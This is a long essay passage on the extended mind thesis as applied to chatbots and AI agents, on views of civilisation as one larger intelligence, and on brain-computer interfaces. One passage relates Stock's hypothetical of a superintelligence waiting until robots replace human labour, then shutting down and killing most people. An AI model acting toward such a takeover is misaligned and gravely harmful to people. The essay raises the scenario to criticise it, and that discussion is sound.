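This reply awkwardly implies that a gullible person's mind extends further than a careful person's, because it holds that lowered defences help to make something part of a mind. Clark did add that trust should suit the normal level of risk, and for a pocket notebook it usually does. The normal level of risk is less obvious for a product that a company can alter overnight.

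### Likeness or complement

The parity principle compares a process outside the head with one inside it, so it hardly applies to tools that do what no brain could do. Hernández-Orallo and Vold, in *AI Extenders* (2019), pointed out that the argument fails where a tool gives people completely new abilities. Anyone hoping for greater-than-human intelligence would care most about those abilities.

A later version of the thesis no longer requires outside structures to resemble inner ones. *Enacting Media* reports that Clark came to emphasise how they "complement our individual cognitive profiles", and writers call such accounts the second wave of the extended mind. Otto's notebook already complemented his memory to some extent, because biological memory reorganises and blends what it stores, whereas an entry in ink stays as he wrote it. An experimenter who could plant a false memory in Inga would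 need a different method for Otto.

On this version, a calculator can be part of a person's thinking because it works differently from a brain and the two fit together well. This account suits computers better, but it loses the simple test of imagining the same process inside the head. Its defenders need another way to tell a complement that has become part of a mind from one that is merely useful, so they face the objection about coupling again. The four conditions on Otto's notebook are still the most definite proposal for where to draw the line.

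### A search engine, a note file and a chatbot

The table applies those conditions to three present-day aids.

| Condition | Search engine | Personal note file | Chatbot or agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulted as a matter of course | By many people | If the owner looks before acting | By heavy users |
| Easy to get at | Yes, with a connection | Yes | Yes for a quick answer, less so for work that takes an agent hours |
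| Automatically endorsed | Not by a careful user | Usually | By some users, at some risk |
| Consciously endorsed in the past | Rarely | Yes | Yes for facts the user stored, no for new reasoning |

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought that the Internet would probably fail several of their criteria for being part of a person's mind, unless the person was unusually reliant on computers, good with them and trusting. Phones have since made access much easier, but Clark still ruled out mobile access to Google because users do not automatically endorse what they find. Search results are other people's statements, and a sensible reader compares them.

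A personal note file is the closest thing to Otto's notebook, but owning one does not make everything in it a belief. If the navigator wrote down a harbour's depth nine years ago, forgot about it and now sails in without checking her notes, the figure is hardly one of her beliefs.

A chatbot can both meet and fail the conditions for being part of a user's mind within one conversation. It serves as a notebook when it repeats an allergy that she asked it to remember last year, but if it then recommends a medicine, it is giving advice she has never considered. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies a tension in the condition about trust. People working with AI often go wrong by endorsing its answers automatically, so someone who uses a language model well will check them, and by the classical conditions the model is then "consulted, not extended". The habits that made Otto's notebook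 part of his mind, such as trusting it without checking, would be careless with a chatbot.

### Reasoning that nobody has endorsed

Suppose a navigator's assistant works overnight and finds a route through a strait that she had never considered. She did not endorse this conclusion in the past, so it fails the fourth condition. If we follow Clark in dropping that condition, and she accepts whatever the assistant proposes, the remaining three do not clearly exclude it. But it would be strange to say that she believed in the new route before the assistant had worked it out, just as Inga does not believe that 777 × 999 is 776,223 merely because she could do the multiplication. Otto's case is different because the entry was already in his notebook before he looked.

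New reasoning therefore doesn't fit well as a stored belief. The assistant's work might still be part of the navigator's thinking, as the button is part of the Tetris player's. That depends on whether she is doing the thinking, and the parity principle supports this claim less well than it did for Tetris. In 2016 the computer program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five, while an employee of its developer, DeepMind, placed its stones on the board. If the program had instead run on an implant in the head of someone who barely knew the rules, and each winning move had simply occurred to him, many people would hesitate to call this his own thinking. The principle applies only where we would not hesitate. The reason for the hesitation may be that nothing he has learned or wants affects the moves, apart from his wish to win. It can't just be that he doesn't know where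 the moves come from, because nobody can inspect the source of an ordinary hunch either.

In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller consider Theodore, a man with an AI adviser on moral questions. The adviser is always available and often advises him, and he always accepts its advice without hesitation. By Clark's three conditions, one could argue that when the adviser reasons about ethics, so does Theodore. Erler and Müller note that this argument depends on the contested thesis that the mind extends into tools, and they also worry about a person who can only repeat the device's reasons. They favour advisers that prompt users to think, or whose advice users weigh and sometimes reject. But a user who weighs the advice no longer endorses it automatically, so by Clark's conditions, using the adviser in this better way makes it less a part of the user's mind.

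Hernández-Orallo and Vold avoid this difficulty by not requiring automatic endorsement. They define a cognitive extender as something outside the body that is coupled to a person to enable or improve thinking, and whose removal takes away at least the whole benefit. The person can end up worse off than before they had the extender if their own ability has weakened in the meantime. An AI extender is one that runs on AI, and unlike a notebook, it can learn about its user and adapt.

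They use translation to show how a person can relate to the same technology in different ways:

- Someone who hands over a whole novel and collects the result has outsourced the work.
- Someone who studies the machine's translations until she can use its methods herself has internalised them. Her mind has improved, but it has not extended, because she no longer needs the machine.
- Someone who works through a text with the program, knows where it tends to fail and corrects what makes no sense has extended her abilities. If she knows a little of both languages, the two together may do much better than either alone.

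Hernández-Orallo and Vold call the program's lack of autonomy "crucial" to seeing this as extension and not as collaboration. Chalmers similarly suggested in a talk that ChatGPT might operate too independently to extend its user's mind. By that standard, the assistant that plans a route overnight is doing outsourced work, even if the same software helped the navigator with her calculations in the afternoon. Some uses of generative AI may not fit neatly into either category. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) coined "midtended" for hybrid work between what a person intends from within and what a tool extends. An example might be a writer who starts a sentence, sees the program's suggested ending and decides that it was what she meant.

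### Whose mind extends

Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, asked whether the machine, rather than the person, could be at the centre and have extensions of its own. They gave an OpenAI language model access to 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words, and called the result Digital Andy. When a user asked a question, an app found the passages closest to it in meaning and sent them to the model along with the question. When asked who Otto was, the model with its default instructions and no passages remarked on the Germanic origins of the name. With the passages, it correctly identified him as the man with the notebook.

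This looks rather like Otto consulting his notes, with two complications. The first is that the model, when instructed to impersonate Clark, could answer some questions about his ideas without the passages, presumably because its training data included his work. The authors did not think this mattered much, since a person who can do long multiplication in her head may still do it on paper. They took the second complication more seriously. Otto decides to open his notebook, whereas the app looked up the passages for the model. The paper concludes that Digital Andy does not qualify as an extended system, although its authors did not all agree on how much weight this point should carry. It adds that newer systems avoid the problem because the model itself decides when to search or call on another program.

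If Otto is at the centre because he triggers the lookup, then an agent that searches databases and runs other programs has some claim to be at the centre of its own extended system. It can also consult people. Suppose the route-planning agent messages the navigator whenever it needs a description of the sky, and then carries on. She is doing for the agent roughly what the notebook did for Otto. Hernández-Orallo and Vold say their definition could cover AI systems that people extend, and Licklider's humanly extended machines would fit it too.

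### Where a mind ends and who controls it

The thesis weakens the supposed difference in kind between implants and external devices such as phones. Clark and Chalmers, like Chislenko, give more weight to what a device does than to where it is, so anyone who counts implants but not phones as true augmentation would need a reason other than location.

The argument that the mind extends into tools has much less bearing on the difference between an aided person and a separate agent. Calling the navigator's receiver part of her mind would not make her think faster, or show whether the ship could do as well without her. It would change how we describe her own ability, but not whether she finds the harbour.

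Something can be part of a mind without being under its owner's control. Keith Butler, a critic of the thesis, argued that outside objects should not count as part of the mind because the brain always makes the final decision. Clark replied that the same test would exclude most of the brain. If only the frontal lobes made final decisions, a person's stored memories would no longer belong to her mind. This is a good reply, but it depends on separating what belongs to a mind from what directs it.

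Otto's notebook could serve someone else's purposes even if it is part of his mind. Suppose a shopkeeper on 51st Street secretly changes the museum's address in the notebook to his own street. Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe a planted entry, but declined to give a general answer. If belief requires that he endorsed the entry in the past, he doesn't believe it. If belief doesn't require this, and he still trusts the notebook, he probably does. Either way, he walks to 51st Street and serves the shopkeeper's purposes. An AI company is in a stronger position than the shopkeeper because it can change how an assistant reasons for all its users at once.

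Clark and Chalmers foresaw that interfering with someone's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that we can apply this idea to AI without settling where a mind ends. Even if a system only supports its user's reasoning from outside, whoever disrupts it owes a justification in proportion to what the user loses.

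## The view that humanity and its technology form one larger intelligence

Otto wrote his notebook himself, but people get most of what they know from others. A navigator, for example, relies on charts, tide tables and a compass that other people developed. Some writers therefore treat all of humanity, together with its machines and records, as the thing that thinks and grows more intelligent. Vinge's network route is one version of this view, and Vinge once said that humanity as a whole was already "a greater-than-human source of wisdom."

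### Metaman

In *Metaman* (1993), the American biophysicist Gregory Stock argued that modern transport and communication had joined people and their technology into a single living creature, in which people are like the cells of an animal. He placed this creature at the end of a series in which, according to Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book, chemicals first formed bacteria, bacteria combined into more complex cells, and those cells combined into many-celled organisms.

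The book compares Metaman to an animal throughout, with trade and transport as its circulation and telecommunications as its nerves. *Mankind Unified, Transcended*, a review by the roboticist Moravec, who agreed with most of the book, describes Metaman's memory as spread over human minds, libraries and electronic data banks. The mass media come closest to consciousness, because they can quickly turn the world's attention to one issue. Metaman has no rivals of its own kind, so it evolves through competition among its parts. People invent devices, buyers adopt or ignore them, the successful ones spread everywhere, and libraries keep a record of how to make them. Moravec thought this process was perhaps a million times as fast as Darwinian evolution.

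Stock meant some of this literally. In passages collected on the website organism.earth, he called humanity and its creations "truly a living entity". He counted machines as parts of its body, just as shells and teeth are parts of an animal even though they are not alive, because living cells made them and built them into the animal's form. He was more careful about the mind, putting words such as "brain" and "memory" in quotation marks. By the brain he meant networks such as science, government and business, which gather information, interpret it and respond. He described planetary consciousness only as something that might evolve. More than thirty years later, in Prisco's *A conversation with Gregory Stock*, he still maintained that Metaman is a real biological entity. However, *Generation AI and the common future of biology and technology* (2025), Mindplex's review of his latest book,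 describes him as ambiguous about whether Metaman has a will of its own.

The literal claim rests on how much people depend on one another and on machines. That dependence is real, but some biologists require more before they call something a new organism. *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* distinguishes changes in how living things store and pass on information from changes that also produce a new unit of natural selection. Writing and the internet changed how people store information, but it is harder to see how selection could act on Metaman, because there is only one and it has no offspring. Metaman is also less like an animal because its parts compete with one another. A body works largely because its cells do not compete, and cells that start to do so can become cancers.

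Scientists who think that people are becoming parts of a larger organism disagree about what that organism is. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes one proposal in which an entire society is slowly turning into a crude organism. In another, the organism is a closed group of people with its own culture, and it first appeared more than half a million years ago. Stock's organism covers the planet and took shape in about the last hundred years.

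### Heylighen's self-producing society

In *The Global Superorganism* (2007), the Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen tried to replace such comparisons with definitions. He defined a living system by autopoiesis, or self-production, a concept from the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps producing its own components. A cell does this with molecules. In society, people use tools to raise and train other people and to make more tools.

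Defining an organism as a system that produces its own parts means that it does not need to have offspring. Heylighen pointed out that a childless woman who can no longer give birth is still alive. The definition also identifies global society as the organism, because only global society comes close to producing all its own parts, while a country or a company imports people, goods and knowledge that it did not produce. Even global society does not fully meet the definition, since it burns fuel that plants made millions of years ago, and Heylighen suggested treating self-production as a matter of degree.

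He then listed the jobs any such system has to do, adapting a scheme by the systems theorist James Grier Miller. Some appear below.

| Job | In an animal | In society |
|---|---|---|
| Take in materials | Eating, breathing | Mining, harvesting |
| Distribute them | Heart and blood vessels | Ships, roads, pipelines |
| Get rid of waste | Kidneys, lungs | Sewers, chimneys |
| Sense changes | Eyes, ears | Reporters, scientists, satellites |
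| Remember | Connections between neurons | Libraries, schools, databases |
| Decide | Brain | Governments, markets, voters |

Heylighen's most useful example is the market, because it shows how a system can regulate itself with nobody in charge. A warm-blooded body senses that its temperature has drifted from about 36.5°C and shivers or sweats until it returns. Similarly, if copper runs short, its price rises, mines produce more, and the price falls again. The price works as the sensor and the mines' response as the correction. The economy controls the supply of copper fairly well this way, without any single person or group directing it.

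Evolution set the target for body temperature. The market's target is demand, the sum of what people want and can pay for, and these wants conflict. The market supplies both cigarettes and the drugs that treat lung cancer. Someone had written down three conditions for Ashby's imaginary economic machine, but nobody has written any down for civilisation. If intelligence is selection toward a target, as Ashby held, then a whole without a single aim has no single level of intelligence, and may be very good at making cheap telephones but poor at avoiding wars.

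A defender can point out that individuals also want incompatible things and still count as intelligent. However, a person who wants both to smoke and to stay healthy has one body and must eventually either smoke or not, while humanity can go on doing both through different people. Heylighen acknowledged that conflicts remain between selfish individuals and groups, and he compared people less to ants than to the cells of sponges and slime moulds, which can also survive alone. He was also less concerned than Stock with whether society is strictly an organism, and asked instead how far it helps to model society as if it were one. By that standard, the market example does well even if Metaman is not alive.

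### Whether intelligence lives in civilisation

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", that a larger system can hold most of the intelligence without being an organism. He pointed out that a gifted person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read and would have met few of the problems that develop a modern mind, and that people with exceptional IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world. He concluded that human brains are "modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves", made up mostly of books, computers, mathematics and institutions. In his view, civilisation might eventually build an AI more intelligent than any one person, but that AI, like a single person, could not build a better one by itself.

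Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He answered the point about IQ by noting that all human brains share nearly the same design, so differences among people are weak evidence about minds built differently. The IQ argument would also prove that no human could walk on the Moon, because even the cleverest chimpanzees failed to build rockets.

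Yudkowsky's main counterexample was the board game Go. Human knowledge of Go fits Chollet's description, since players built it up together over many generations and no newcomer could rediscover it alone. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started with none of their games. It played against itself for three days and became far better than any human player. Yudkowsky argued that a single system can therefore get well beyond what civilisation has achieved, and that anyone who thinks this can't happen in AI design has to explain why that task is special.

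Go is an unusually favourable case because its rules are complete and the score shows who won, so a program can produce its own experience by playing millions of games against itself. A program studying a new drug can't learn how the drug affects patients this way. Language models, which learned from human writing, fit Chollet's picture better than AlphaGo Zero does. Civilisation also supplies their electricity and chips, but supplying these doesn't mean it directs what the models do.

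Chollet seems right about where human ability comes from, but his essay does not show that every capable system must keep drawing on human minds in the same way. Yudkowsky asked why an AI couldn't have its own equivalents of books and instruments, connected to it far more directly than a library is to a reader. He also thought the distinction between one mind and many mattered little. If a hundred programs together behave as though they had one goal, the consequences for everyone else are the same as if they were one program.

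### What groups add

Both sides cite a 1999 chess game in which the world champion, Garry Kasparov, beat thousands of people playing together over the internet. The crowd discussed its moves in a forum, guided by four chess masters. Yudkowsky took its loss as a sign that human brains combine inefficiently, because speech and writing carry so little information from one brain to another. The physicist Michael Nielsen listed the same game among the successes of collective intelligence. Both could be right, since a crowd may play much better than its typical member and still lose to the world champion.

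In 2010, Anita Woolley and colleagues gave groups of people a range of tasks to do together, including visual puzzles, brainstorming, moral dilemmas and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. Individuals show the same pattern, which psychologists summarise as general intelligence, or *g*, and Woolley's team called the group equivalent *c*. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* reports that the two original studies covered 192 groups, and that *c* accounted for about 43 to 44 per cent of the variation in their scores. *c* also predicted how groups did on a further task, with a correlation of 0.52 for computer draughts and 0.28 for architectural design. Squaring those correlations shows that *c* could account for about 27 per cent of the differences between groups in draughts and 8 per cent in architectural design.

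The members' own intelligence seemed to matter surprisingly little. Their average IQ correlated only 0.15 with *c*. Groups did better when members spoke for more equal shares of the time and were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes. If this is right, a manager could raise a group's intelligence by changing how its members talk to each other.

Other researchers have had trouble reproducing the *c* factor. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) combined results from 857 groups and found that *c* had a correlation of 0.26 with performance on later tasks, which explains about 7 per cent of the differences in performance. The correlation for average IQ was only 0.06, but that figure came from just 366 groups, and earlier reviews of the wider literature had put it at 0.28. More worryingly, Woolley and affiliated researchers reproduced the factor each time they tried, while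 all independent attempts failed at least in part.

Woolley's side later pooled 22 of its own studies, covering 1,356 groups, and again found that *c* explained 44 per cent of the variation. But Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found that members' individual IQs explained about 80 per cent of the differences between groups. In *High-performing teams*, Rowe, Hattie and Munro (2024) tested 85 students in 29 groups and found that two factors fit the data better than one, though 29 groups is a small sample for this kind of analysis.

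A factor like *c* ranks groups against one another, so neither side's figures show that groups outperform their members. A group at either end of the ranking might do better or worse than its best member would have done alone. The research is relevant to whether groups have a stable ability of their own, which would make it more reasonable to speak of a group's intelligence, but the evidence for such an ability is mixed.

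### Larger populations and their tools

Larger populations should have more technology, for two reasons. If each person is equally likely to invent something, more people will make more inventions. Larger populations should also lose fewer skills. Suppose one adult in twenty can build a canoe, and each builder has a one-in-ten chance of dying without having taught anybody. A band of 40 adults has two builders, so the skill has a one-in-a-hundred chance of vanishing in each generation. A population of 400 adults has twenty builders, and the chance is one in a hundred billion billion.

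Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, tested the prediction on 40 farming and herding peoples. Those with larger populations had more kinds of tools for getting food, and more complex ones, even after the researchers accounted for other influences. The relationship is less consistent elsewhere, and *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* notes that population size may predict more about food producers than about hunter-gatherers. Contact between groups also complicates the population count, because a small group can borrow from its neighbours.

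Tasmania is the best-known case of a population apparently losing skills. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich explained the loss of some tools there with a model in which a small, isolated population cannot maintain complex skills. According to *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory*, critics replied that other small populations have kept highly complex technologies, and that the model's effect shrinks under more realistic assumptions. Tasmanians lost simple bone tools, but they also made canoes, clothes and stone tools after they became isolated.

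In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing those made by one, two or four earlier participants, and later participants learned from theirs in turn. Those who saw more planes had better ones available to copy. Contrary to expectation, the planes flew further over the generations only when each person saw a single earlier design, and the improvement was about the same as when people practised alone. The researchers suspected that seeing several designs at once had overloaded people's working memory.

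Folding paper for a few minutes is very different from building canoes for centuries, so I would not give this experiment as much weight as the records of farming peoples.

It does identify a bottleneck that the simple argument leaves out. Individual people have to take in the knowledge, and a larger store is useful only to someone who can find the right part of it.

### Why the collective was easier to augment

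Search engines address that bottleneck directly. In the early 1990s, Nielsen expected computers to make individuals smarter by taking over one mental task after another. About fifteen years later, in *Why Augmenting Collective Intelligence is Easier than Augmenting Individual Intelligence*, he found that individual aids had progressed slowly, while collective ones had progressed spectacularly. If he had to give up his calculator or Google, he would give up the calculator.

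Nielsen's explanation is that people who work together have to put their thoughts into words or other symbols. Computers can read these, but have no such access to what goes on inside a brain. Google, for example, found useful pages by analysing the links that millions of people had made for their own reasons. Linux and Wikipedia are collective in a stricter sense, whereas only one person makes each Google search, so Nielsen admitted that he was stretching the term and suggested "collective augmentation of intelligence" as a more literal name.

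Nielsen offered no measurements, though he thought it would be fun to give two groups an IQ test and let only one use the web. His explanation has held up well. It helps explain why developers had so much text for training language models, since people had already written it to share with each other.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, such as language, writing and bureaucracy, and that the next will come from billions of people interacting with even more AI agents. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, so the accounting system was in a sense more intelligent than he was.

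Evans and colleagues also report that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often produce something like a debate among several points of view. Training that rewarded only correct answers increased this behaviour, and accuracy improved when the researchers deliberately strengthened it. They take this as evidence that good reasoning is social. It may well be, but the debate took place inside one model, which suggests that intelligence could be social without including people.

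### What becomes of the parts

Moravec admired *Metaman* but thought Stock had neglected the danger of relying on a single global organism. Stock stressed that such an organism could survive a plague or drought that devastated a continent. Moravec replied that close connections also let failures spread, as in depressions, speculative bubbles and nationwide power cuts. He added that nobody understands the whole system well enough to rule out something worse. He would feel more confident once there were several Metamen, spread across the solar system or around nearby stars.

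Stock's own later remarks strengthen this objection. In *How AI Will Shape Personhood with Gregory Stock (Part 2)*, an interview on the podcast Hunger for Wholeness, he estimated that a solar storm would kill 95 per cent of the population if it knocked out technology even briefly. The figure is a guess, but if it is anywhere near right, most people are no longer much like Heylighen's sponge cells, which can live alone.

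Moravec's other objection was that people may not remain useful parts. Stock had written that humans and machines were collaborating, not competing. Moravec thought Stock greatly overstated the long-term importance of the human form, since automation was already pushing people out of productive work. In Moravec's view, they could hope for "a comfortable retirement", or for help in turning themselves into something more useful.

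Stock argues that technology depends on people as much as people depend on it. If everyone disappeared, he said in the interview, the power grids would soon fail, however intelligent the machines were. In *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!*, an extract from his latest book, he adds that an AI would have little reason to get rid of people, who already work day and night to build its data centres and mine its minerals.

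The same extract describes how an AI could do without people. In a scenario that Stock does not expect, a superintelligence waits a hundred years while people and machines together build robots that can do everything humans do. It then switches itself off. Within months, 95 per cent of people are dead, and the machines restart in a world that no longer needs human maintenance. Even without the killing, the scenario undermines Stock's reassurance, because people are indispensable only until the robots are good enough. How soon that happens is an engineering question that calling everyone part of one organism does not answer.

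An organism also doesn't necessarily look after its parts for their own sake. In the interview, Stock compared people who want to steer technology to two red blood cells discussing how to control the body, and added that there is no better place to be a red blood cell. A body supplies its red cells with what they need, but it breaks them down after about four months and makes new ones. This is no loss to a cell, which has no plans, but people have plans and could lose their influence over institutions that continue to run smoothly.

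If civilisation is the unit, a separate agent may be just one more component. A fleet of self-steering ships would keep Metaman's goods circulating even with nobody on the bridge, and the whole might become more intelligent as a result. Evans and colleagues expect most of the minds in the next intelligence explosion to be non-biological, though they insist that humans will remain involved. The navigator would still want to know whether she had a role in the fleet and whether it was still carrying what people wanted.

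## The case for and against joining computers to the brain

Someone who worries about falling behind software could try to connect to it more closely through a brain-computer interface. Phones and laptops send information to the brain through the senses and receive instructions through the muscles. A brain-computer interface bypasses one or both. In most current versions, a surgeon places electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. When the user tries to move a hand or say a word, the electrodes record the activity of nearby neurons, and software converts it into cursor movements or text. Some people expect such devices to replace external tools and eventually to join people with AI. Others think the devices would give a healthy person very little that a screen and a microphone don't already provide.

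### Arguments for merging

Elon Musk, who co-founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, gave the best-known argument for joining computers to the brain. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, quote him as saying that people need a high-bandwidth interface to be "symbiotic with AI", because communicating through the fingers is "just too slow". Computers can exchange billions of bits in the time a person takes to type two words. A machine that works with a person therefore spends most of its time waiting, which gives whoever runs it a reason to stop consulting the person. If the slow connection is what limits people, a faster one would let them keep up with the machine.

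The inventor Ray Kurzweil wanted to extend the brain as well as speed up its link to computers. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and later books, he predicted that microscopic robots would enter the brain through its blood vessels and connect the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, to computers elsewhere. He argued that our ancestors became capable of language and science when they evolved more neocortex, and that the skull would not limit the size of an artificial extension. This resembles the idea of an extra cortical layer, which Vinge took from David Brin.

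Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, also favours merging, but for another reason. In *The Merge* (2017), he argued that two species will come into conflict if both want to be dominant, so people and AI should form one team. Otherwise, people might be only "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence". He thought the merge had already begun, since phones and social media feeds were influencing what people did and felt. He wrote that it could take the form of electrodes, or that everyone could become "really close friends with a chatbot".

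A faster connection might not solve Altman's problem, because rivals can communicate quickly and still compete. In most of his examples of the merge, the machine influences the person, and he admitted that he found the algorithms very hard to resist. A faster connection could strengthen that influence. By May 2026 his emphasis had changed, at least in public. The Nation (2026) quotes him saying that OpenAI wants to build tools to augment people, "not entities to replace them".

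### How much a person can take in and give out

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from computers outside the body, with far less risk and expense. The retina already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and a large part of the brain specialises in interpreting them. Sending it more data would not make anyone think faster unless the rest of the brain improved too.

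Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve higher than Bostrom does, at up to 100 million bits per second. The highest rate they list for reading is 45 bits per second, so even on Bostrom's figure the eye can carry over 200,000 times as much information as a reader extracts. Angle, who heads the implant company Paradromics, agrees with Bostrom on this point. He writes in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that more sensory input is unlikely to raise the rate at which people think.

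Musk was talking about output, where the natural channels carry much less information. Zheng and Meister measured these channels in bits, as Ashby did, and counted only differences that matter to the task. An advanced typist copies about 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist works at about 10 bits per second. The typist slows down drastically when copying random letters, which suggests that finger speed is not the main limit.

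In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. In one world-record performance, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds, taking in 11.8 bits per second, and then solved it in about 7.3 seconds. Studying the cube took about three-quarters as long as solving it, when it should have taken far less time if slow hands were the bottleneck.

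From many such cases, Zheng and Meister estimate that human behaviour runs at roughly 10 bits per second. Their estimates for individual tasks range from 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as much as 50 for recognising objects, and those for speech differ by a factor of three. But a factor of three or five is small compared with the gap that Musk hoped to close. Zheng and Meister suggest that he use a telephone instead of an implant, because they predict that his brain would communicate through the implant at about the same 10 bits per second.

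Musk's defenders can reply that all these measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. Perhaps thoughts form much faster than anyone can express them, as many people feel they do. Zheng and Meister call this feeling the "Musk illusion". At 10 bits per second, a person can choose any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, actions in the next second, and may mistake this freedom for an ability to do them all at once. Jiang (2026), however, leaves open whether such faster thought exists in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*. The cube example is some evidence against it, though studying a cube is different from having an idea.

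Even a perfect link between brain and computer would leave much of the work to the person. Suppose someone who types 50 words a minute takes an hour to write 1,000 words. Typing takes up 20 minutes of that hour, so an instantaneous link would cut the total to 40 minutes.

### What implants can do in 2026

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* describes nearly two years of home use by a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. According to UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026), a surgeon had placed 256 electrodes in a brain area that coordinates speech. The man, Casey Harrell, used the system for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He produced almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute, and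 judged 92 per cent of his sentences at least mostly correct. In tests where he tried to say words shown on a screen, the software identified over 99 per cent of them correctly.

At 56 words a minute, two million words take about 580 hours to say, so Harrell was speaking for roughly 15 per cent of the time he used the system. Faster speech would surely make conversation easier for him, but it would not shorten the time he spends listening, reading and thinking.

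Other groups have decoded attempted finger movements. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) reports a top speed of 22 words a minute, with 1.6 per cent of words wrong, after as few as 30 practice sentences. Neuralink's participants have reached 40 words a minute, and the company aims to reach 140 with speech, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment* puts the record for decoded speech at 78 words a minute, and *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* adds that a quarter of those words were wrong.

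The table converts these speeds to bits in the way Zheng and Meister do, at five characters a word and one bit a character.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Finger-typing implant (Brown University) | 22 | 1.8 |
| Typing on a smartphone | 36 | 3.0 |
| Finger-typing implant (Neuralink) | 40 | 3.3 |
| Speech implant at home (UC Davis Health) | 56 | 4.7 |
| Record speech implant | 78 | 6.5, less for errors |
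| Advanced typist | 120 | 10 |
| Comfortable narration | 160 | 13 |

All the implants are slower than talking. A healthy person can go from 3 bits per second on a phone keyboard to about 13 by dictating.

Cursor control comes closer to exceeding normal ability. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which collects the company's own figures, reports that able-bodied people average 8 to 10 bits per second with a mouse, and that one participant passed 10 in his first week with the implant. These bits measure target selection on a screen, so they are not directly comparable with bits of English. On a grid of 1,024 squares, each correct choice counts as 10 bits, so 10 bits per second means about one correct choice a second. The participant was slightly faster than an average mouse user, which is remarkable for someone with paralysis but would hardly justify surgery for anyone else.

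Paradromics reports over 200 bits per second for its implant. That figure measures how much information the device collects, not how fast anyone communicates. Extra capacity can still help. Angle gives the example of a speed camera, which needs a sharp picture to read a licence plate even though the number itself takes only a few bytes. Similarly, an implant may have to record a lot of brain activity to recover a few bits reliably.

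Only about a hundred people worldwide had received implanted interfaces in trials by October 2026, according to Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales*. Neuralink accounts for more than 30 of them, according to Silverman, in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. In November the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to start a pivotal trial of its implant, which remains experimental. A pivotal trial can support an application to sell a device.

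Some newer companies want to avoid opening the skull. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, raised $252 million from OpenAI and others in January 2026. Merge and a smaller rival, Bridge Neurotech, grew out of a non-profit organisation that used ultrasound to track blood flow in the brain, which rises where neurons are active. Bridge is enrolling people in its first study. Ultrasound appeals because it may cover much more of the brain than electrodes do. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) estimates that 1,000 electrodes capture at most 0.001 per cent of the brain. However, blood flow takes a second or more to respond to neural activity, so a device that reads it may be slow to detect a decision.

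### Restoring an ability and exceeding it

Harrell's brain could already form sentences, so his implant had to replace only the damaged route from his brain to his mouth. More electrodes and better software can make that replacement more accurate. But to communicate ten times faster, a healthy person would also have to form and choose sentences ten times faster. Jiang therefore expects large gains at first and then diminishing returns.

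A designer might try to get round this by reading thoughts before the person has finished choosing. Jiang points out that a word can be active in the brain's language system while it is only one of several candidates. People also read silently, imagine conversations and suppress remarks. Waiting for the user to confirm what she meant would limit the system to her speed, but without confirmation it would be sending out a guess. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI expects AI to "interpret intent" from limited and noisy signals. This could save users a lot of effort, but it would also leave more of the message to the software.

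Writing information into the brain is harder to judge. The speech implants in trials only read brain activity, so they don't yet provide the two-way connection that merging suggests. Bostrom doubted that people could exchange knowledge as computers exchange files, because each brain develops its own way of representing things. The pattern that represents a lighthouse in one person's brain would probably mean nothing in another's. Jiang makes a similar argument about physical skills. A pianist's brain activity would not let someone else play unless it also matched that person's hands, muscles and way of correcting errors, though stimulation might speed up practice.

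There may be exceptions. *Prosthetic connectivity*, a speculative blog post by tsvibt, considers data that eyes handle badly, such as the internal activity of a large neural network. On a screen, thousands of changing values look like static, and the viewer has to keep finding the relevant ones. An implant could send each value to the same few neurons every time, and the brain might learn to use the signals, though this is untested. For simpler additions, such as a compass or infrared vision, tsvibt thinks an implant's advantage over special glasses would come nowhere near justifying brain surgery.

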